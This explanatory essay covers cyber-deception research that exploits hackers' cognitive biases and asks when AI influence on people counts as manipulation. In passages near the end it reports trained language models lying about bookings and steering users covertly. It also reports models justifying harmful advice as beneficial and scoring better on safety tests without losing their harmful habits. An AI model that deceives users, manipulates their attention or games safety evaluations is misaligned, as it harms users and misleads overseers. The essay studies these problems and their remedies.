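Computer security researchers have tried to exploit the human limits of hackers. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funds a programme, ReSCIND, that aims to use attackers' psychological weaknesses to waste their time and effort. People designed the tricks in these experiments, so the results show whether the weaknesses are exploitable but not whether an AI system would discover them.

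Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, recruited 61 people with hacking skills. Each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated company network of 38 machines, 13 of which formed the route to the most valuable data. For 41 participants, the researchers planted "triggers" along the way. These included accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights, and a note containing passwords that offered a quick but risky shortcut. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, describe another trigger that targeted attention more directly. It used files with memorable names, which drew attackers away from important ones.

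The main comparison was between 20 people who saw no triggers and a later group of 22 who did. Those without triggers aimed 67.8% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 49.5% for those with triggers (*p* = 0.003). The group without triggers also got further into the network, although the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.0495) and most participants never passed the second of 12 stages. The group with triggers set off more security alerts on one important machine, which would make real attackers easier to catch.

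The evidence is less clear about which triggers worked. The note with passwords seems to have drawn many attackers to the machine that held it. The misleading accounts did not clearly change how people used administrator accounts, and a password-protected decoy file was associated with fewer alerts. The groups also took part in different months, so the triggers may not have been the only difference between them.

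A smaller study had mixed results. Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, gave participants at two security conferences a website with two pages, one of them vulnerable. Some participants saw a log where 60% of entries mentioned the harmless page and 30% the vulnerable one. The log did not significantly change which page people tried first. At one conference, participants who saw the log spent an average of 31 seconds per visit on harmless pages, compared with 9.5 seconds for the others (*p* = 0.016). At the other conference, those who saw it spent less time on vulnerable pages, 5.7 seconds compared with 17.2 (*p* = 0.008).

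These differences are less convincing than they look. There are eight possible comparisons across two conferences, two versions of the challenge and two kinds of page, and a standard correction for that many would require a *p*-value below about 0.006. The calculation also seems to treat every page visit as independent, although only 16 people took part in this challenge at the first conference. Hitaj and colleagues call the overall results slightly contradictory.

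The closest parallel to a StarCraft raid comes from Charles River Analytics, a company in the same programme. It let attackers make some progress and then threatened what they had gained, so that they worked to protect it instead of advancing. The company counts this among its most effective approaches. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists 34 participants for the task with threatened losses. In another study, 111 people with security experience made choices in simulated attacks (IARPA, 2025). The study tested weaknesses including choice overload, the difficulty of deciding well among too many options.

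A program could also decide when to use such tricks. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) models an attacker who gradually works out which deception a defender is using. The defender can switch to another only a limited number of times. In simulations, good timing improved the defender's total reward by at least 40%, but the advantage shrank the longer the attacker stayed in the system, just as feints become less effective when repeated.

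### When is distraction manipulation?

StarCraft players admire a good feint, but few people would admire a bank that distracted its customers while raising its fees. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems using four criteria:

- *Incentive*: influencing the person increases the system's reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system acts as if it were planning to have this influence. This does not require consciousness. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system changes its behaviour to keep its influence.
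- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- *Harm*: the person would have been better off if the system had not acted this way.

A feint by a trained agent can meet the first three, and it may make the opponent lose the game. The feint is still fair play because the opponent chose a game that allows both sides to deceive each other, knows that feints are likely and risks little by losing. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it are not being manipulated. StarCraft players don't know about each feint in advance, but they have agreed to face feints. Even the people who unknowingly played AlphaStar online had agreed to this.

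People who allow notifications have agreed to receive messages, but probably not to let a program learn when they find messages hardest to ignore. The incentive is clear and the influence may be covert, but the harm depends on whether the person is glad to have opened the app. The false booking is a clearer case, because the user didn't know about the failure and could end up without a ticket.

Intent is the hardest criterion to judge. Williams and colleagues had some trained models write out their reasoning before replying. The models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so their stated reasons don't reliably show what they had learned to do.

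There is also disagreement about what counts as harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider it harmful to bypass someone's ability to reason, even if nothing bad follows. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A misleading notification that wastes one minute would be harmful by Akbulut and colleagues' standard, but probably not harmful enough for the Act to prohibit it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adds that covertness is a useful sign of manipulation but can mislead regulators who rely on it alone.

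Deceiving a hacker is covert, deliberate and meant to leave the hacker worse off, and the hacker has not agreed to it. The defender can justify this as self-defence, but a shop or social network cannot claim self-defence against its own users.

### Objections and remedies

Skills learned in one game rarely transfer to another task, and the adversaries in the two-square task worked poorly even on a different kind of learner. But the concern does not depend on transfer, because a system can learn such skills directly from its own objective. Douyin's notification system learned to time its interruptions because its objective rewarded this. Language models may also generalise more than game agents do. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits learned in one of their settings often appeared in others.

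A StarCraft player who stops to think loses workers, but someone talking to a chatbot can wait a day, look something up or ask a friend. Experiments that prevent this may therefore exaggerate the danger. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, did not let participants leave the browser window, so that they would not discover that the study's charities were invented. But pausing protects people only if they suspect something, and a customer who thinks their ticket is booked has no reason to check.

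Designers of a notification system can change what it is rewarded for, which a StarCraft player cannot do to an opponent. LinkedIn's system loses reward for sending too many notifications, partly to protect people's limited attention, and Douyin's loses reward when people switch notifications off. But these penalties cover only what the company measures. Suppose 1,000 notifications bring 20 extra visits and cause one person to switch them off. Even if a switch-off subtracts one point, as much as a visit adds, the system gains 19 points. It still gains 19 if the notifications also interrupt 200 people at work and the company doesn't measure those interruptions.

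Carroll and colleagues discuss more general solutions. Developers could heavily penalise a system for influencing people, or train it with a model in which its actions have no effect on things like the user's mood or beliefs, so that trying to change them would bring no reward. Both are difficult because many useful systems are supposed to influence people. A program that teaches mathematics, for example, has to change what its students believe. A company could also ask people how much time they want to spend on its app next month and use the answer as a target, although this may conflict with its financial interests.

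Attempts to correct a model's behaviour during training have had mixed success. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful habits. It did raise the models' scores on standard safety tests, making them look safer than they were. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. In *CogManip*, instructions to be objective and respect the user's autonomy tended to reduce the most harmful kinds of manipulation.

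Other remedies change what the user sees. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. A chronological feed takes away the ranking system's control over what comes first, but the platform loses some engagement. In the simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, the loss averaged 1.5 retweets per user, while people's attention spread more evenly over the accounts they already followed.

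Slowing the interaction would address limited attention most directly. Douyin's system already blocks new notifications for a fixed period after it sends one and after a person uses the app. But these periods last minutes rather than hours, and they are meant to prevent occasional bursts of spam. A company could randomly vary the periods from ten minutes to a day and later ask people which visits they were glad they made. If longer periods mainly eliminated visits that people regretted, the system had probably been gaining visits by reaching people when they were easy to distract.
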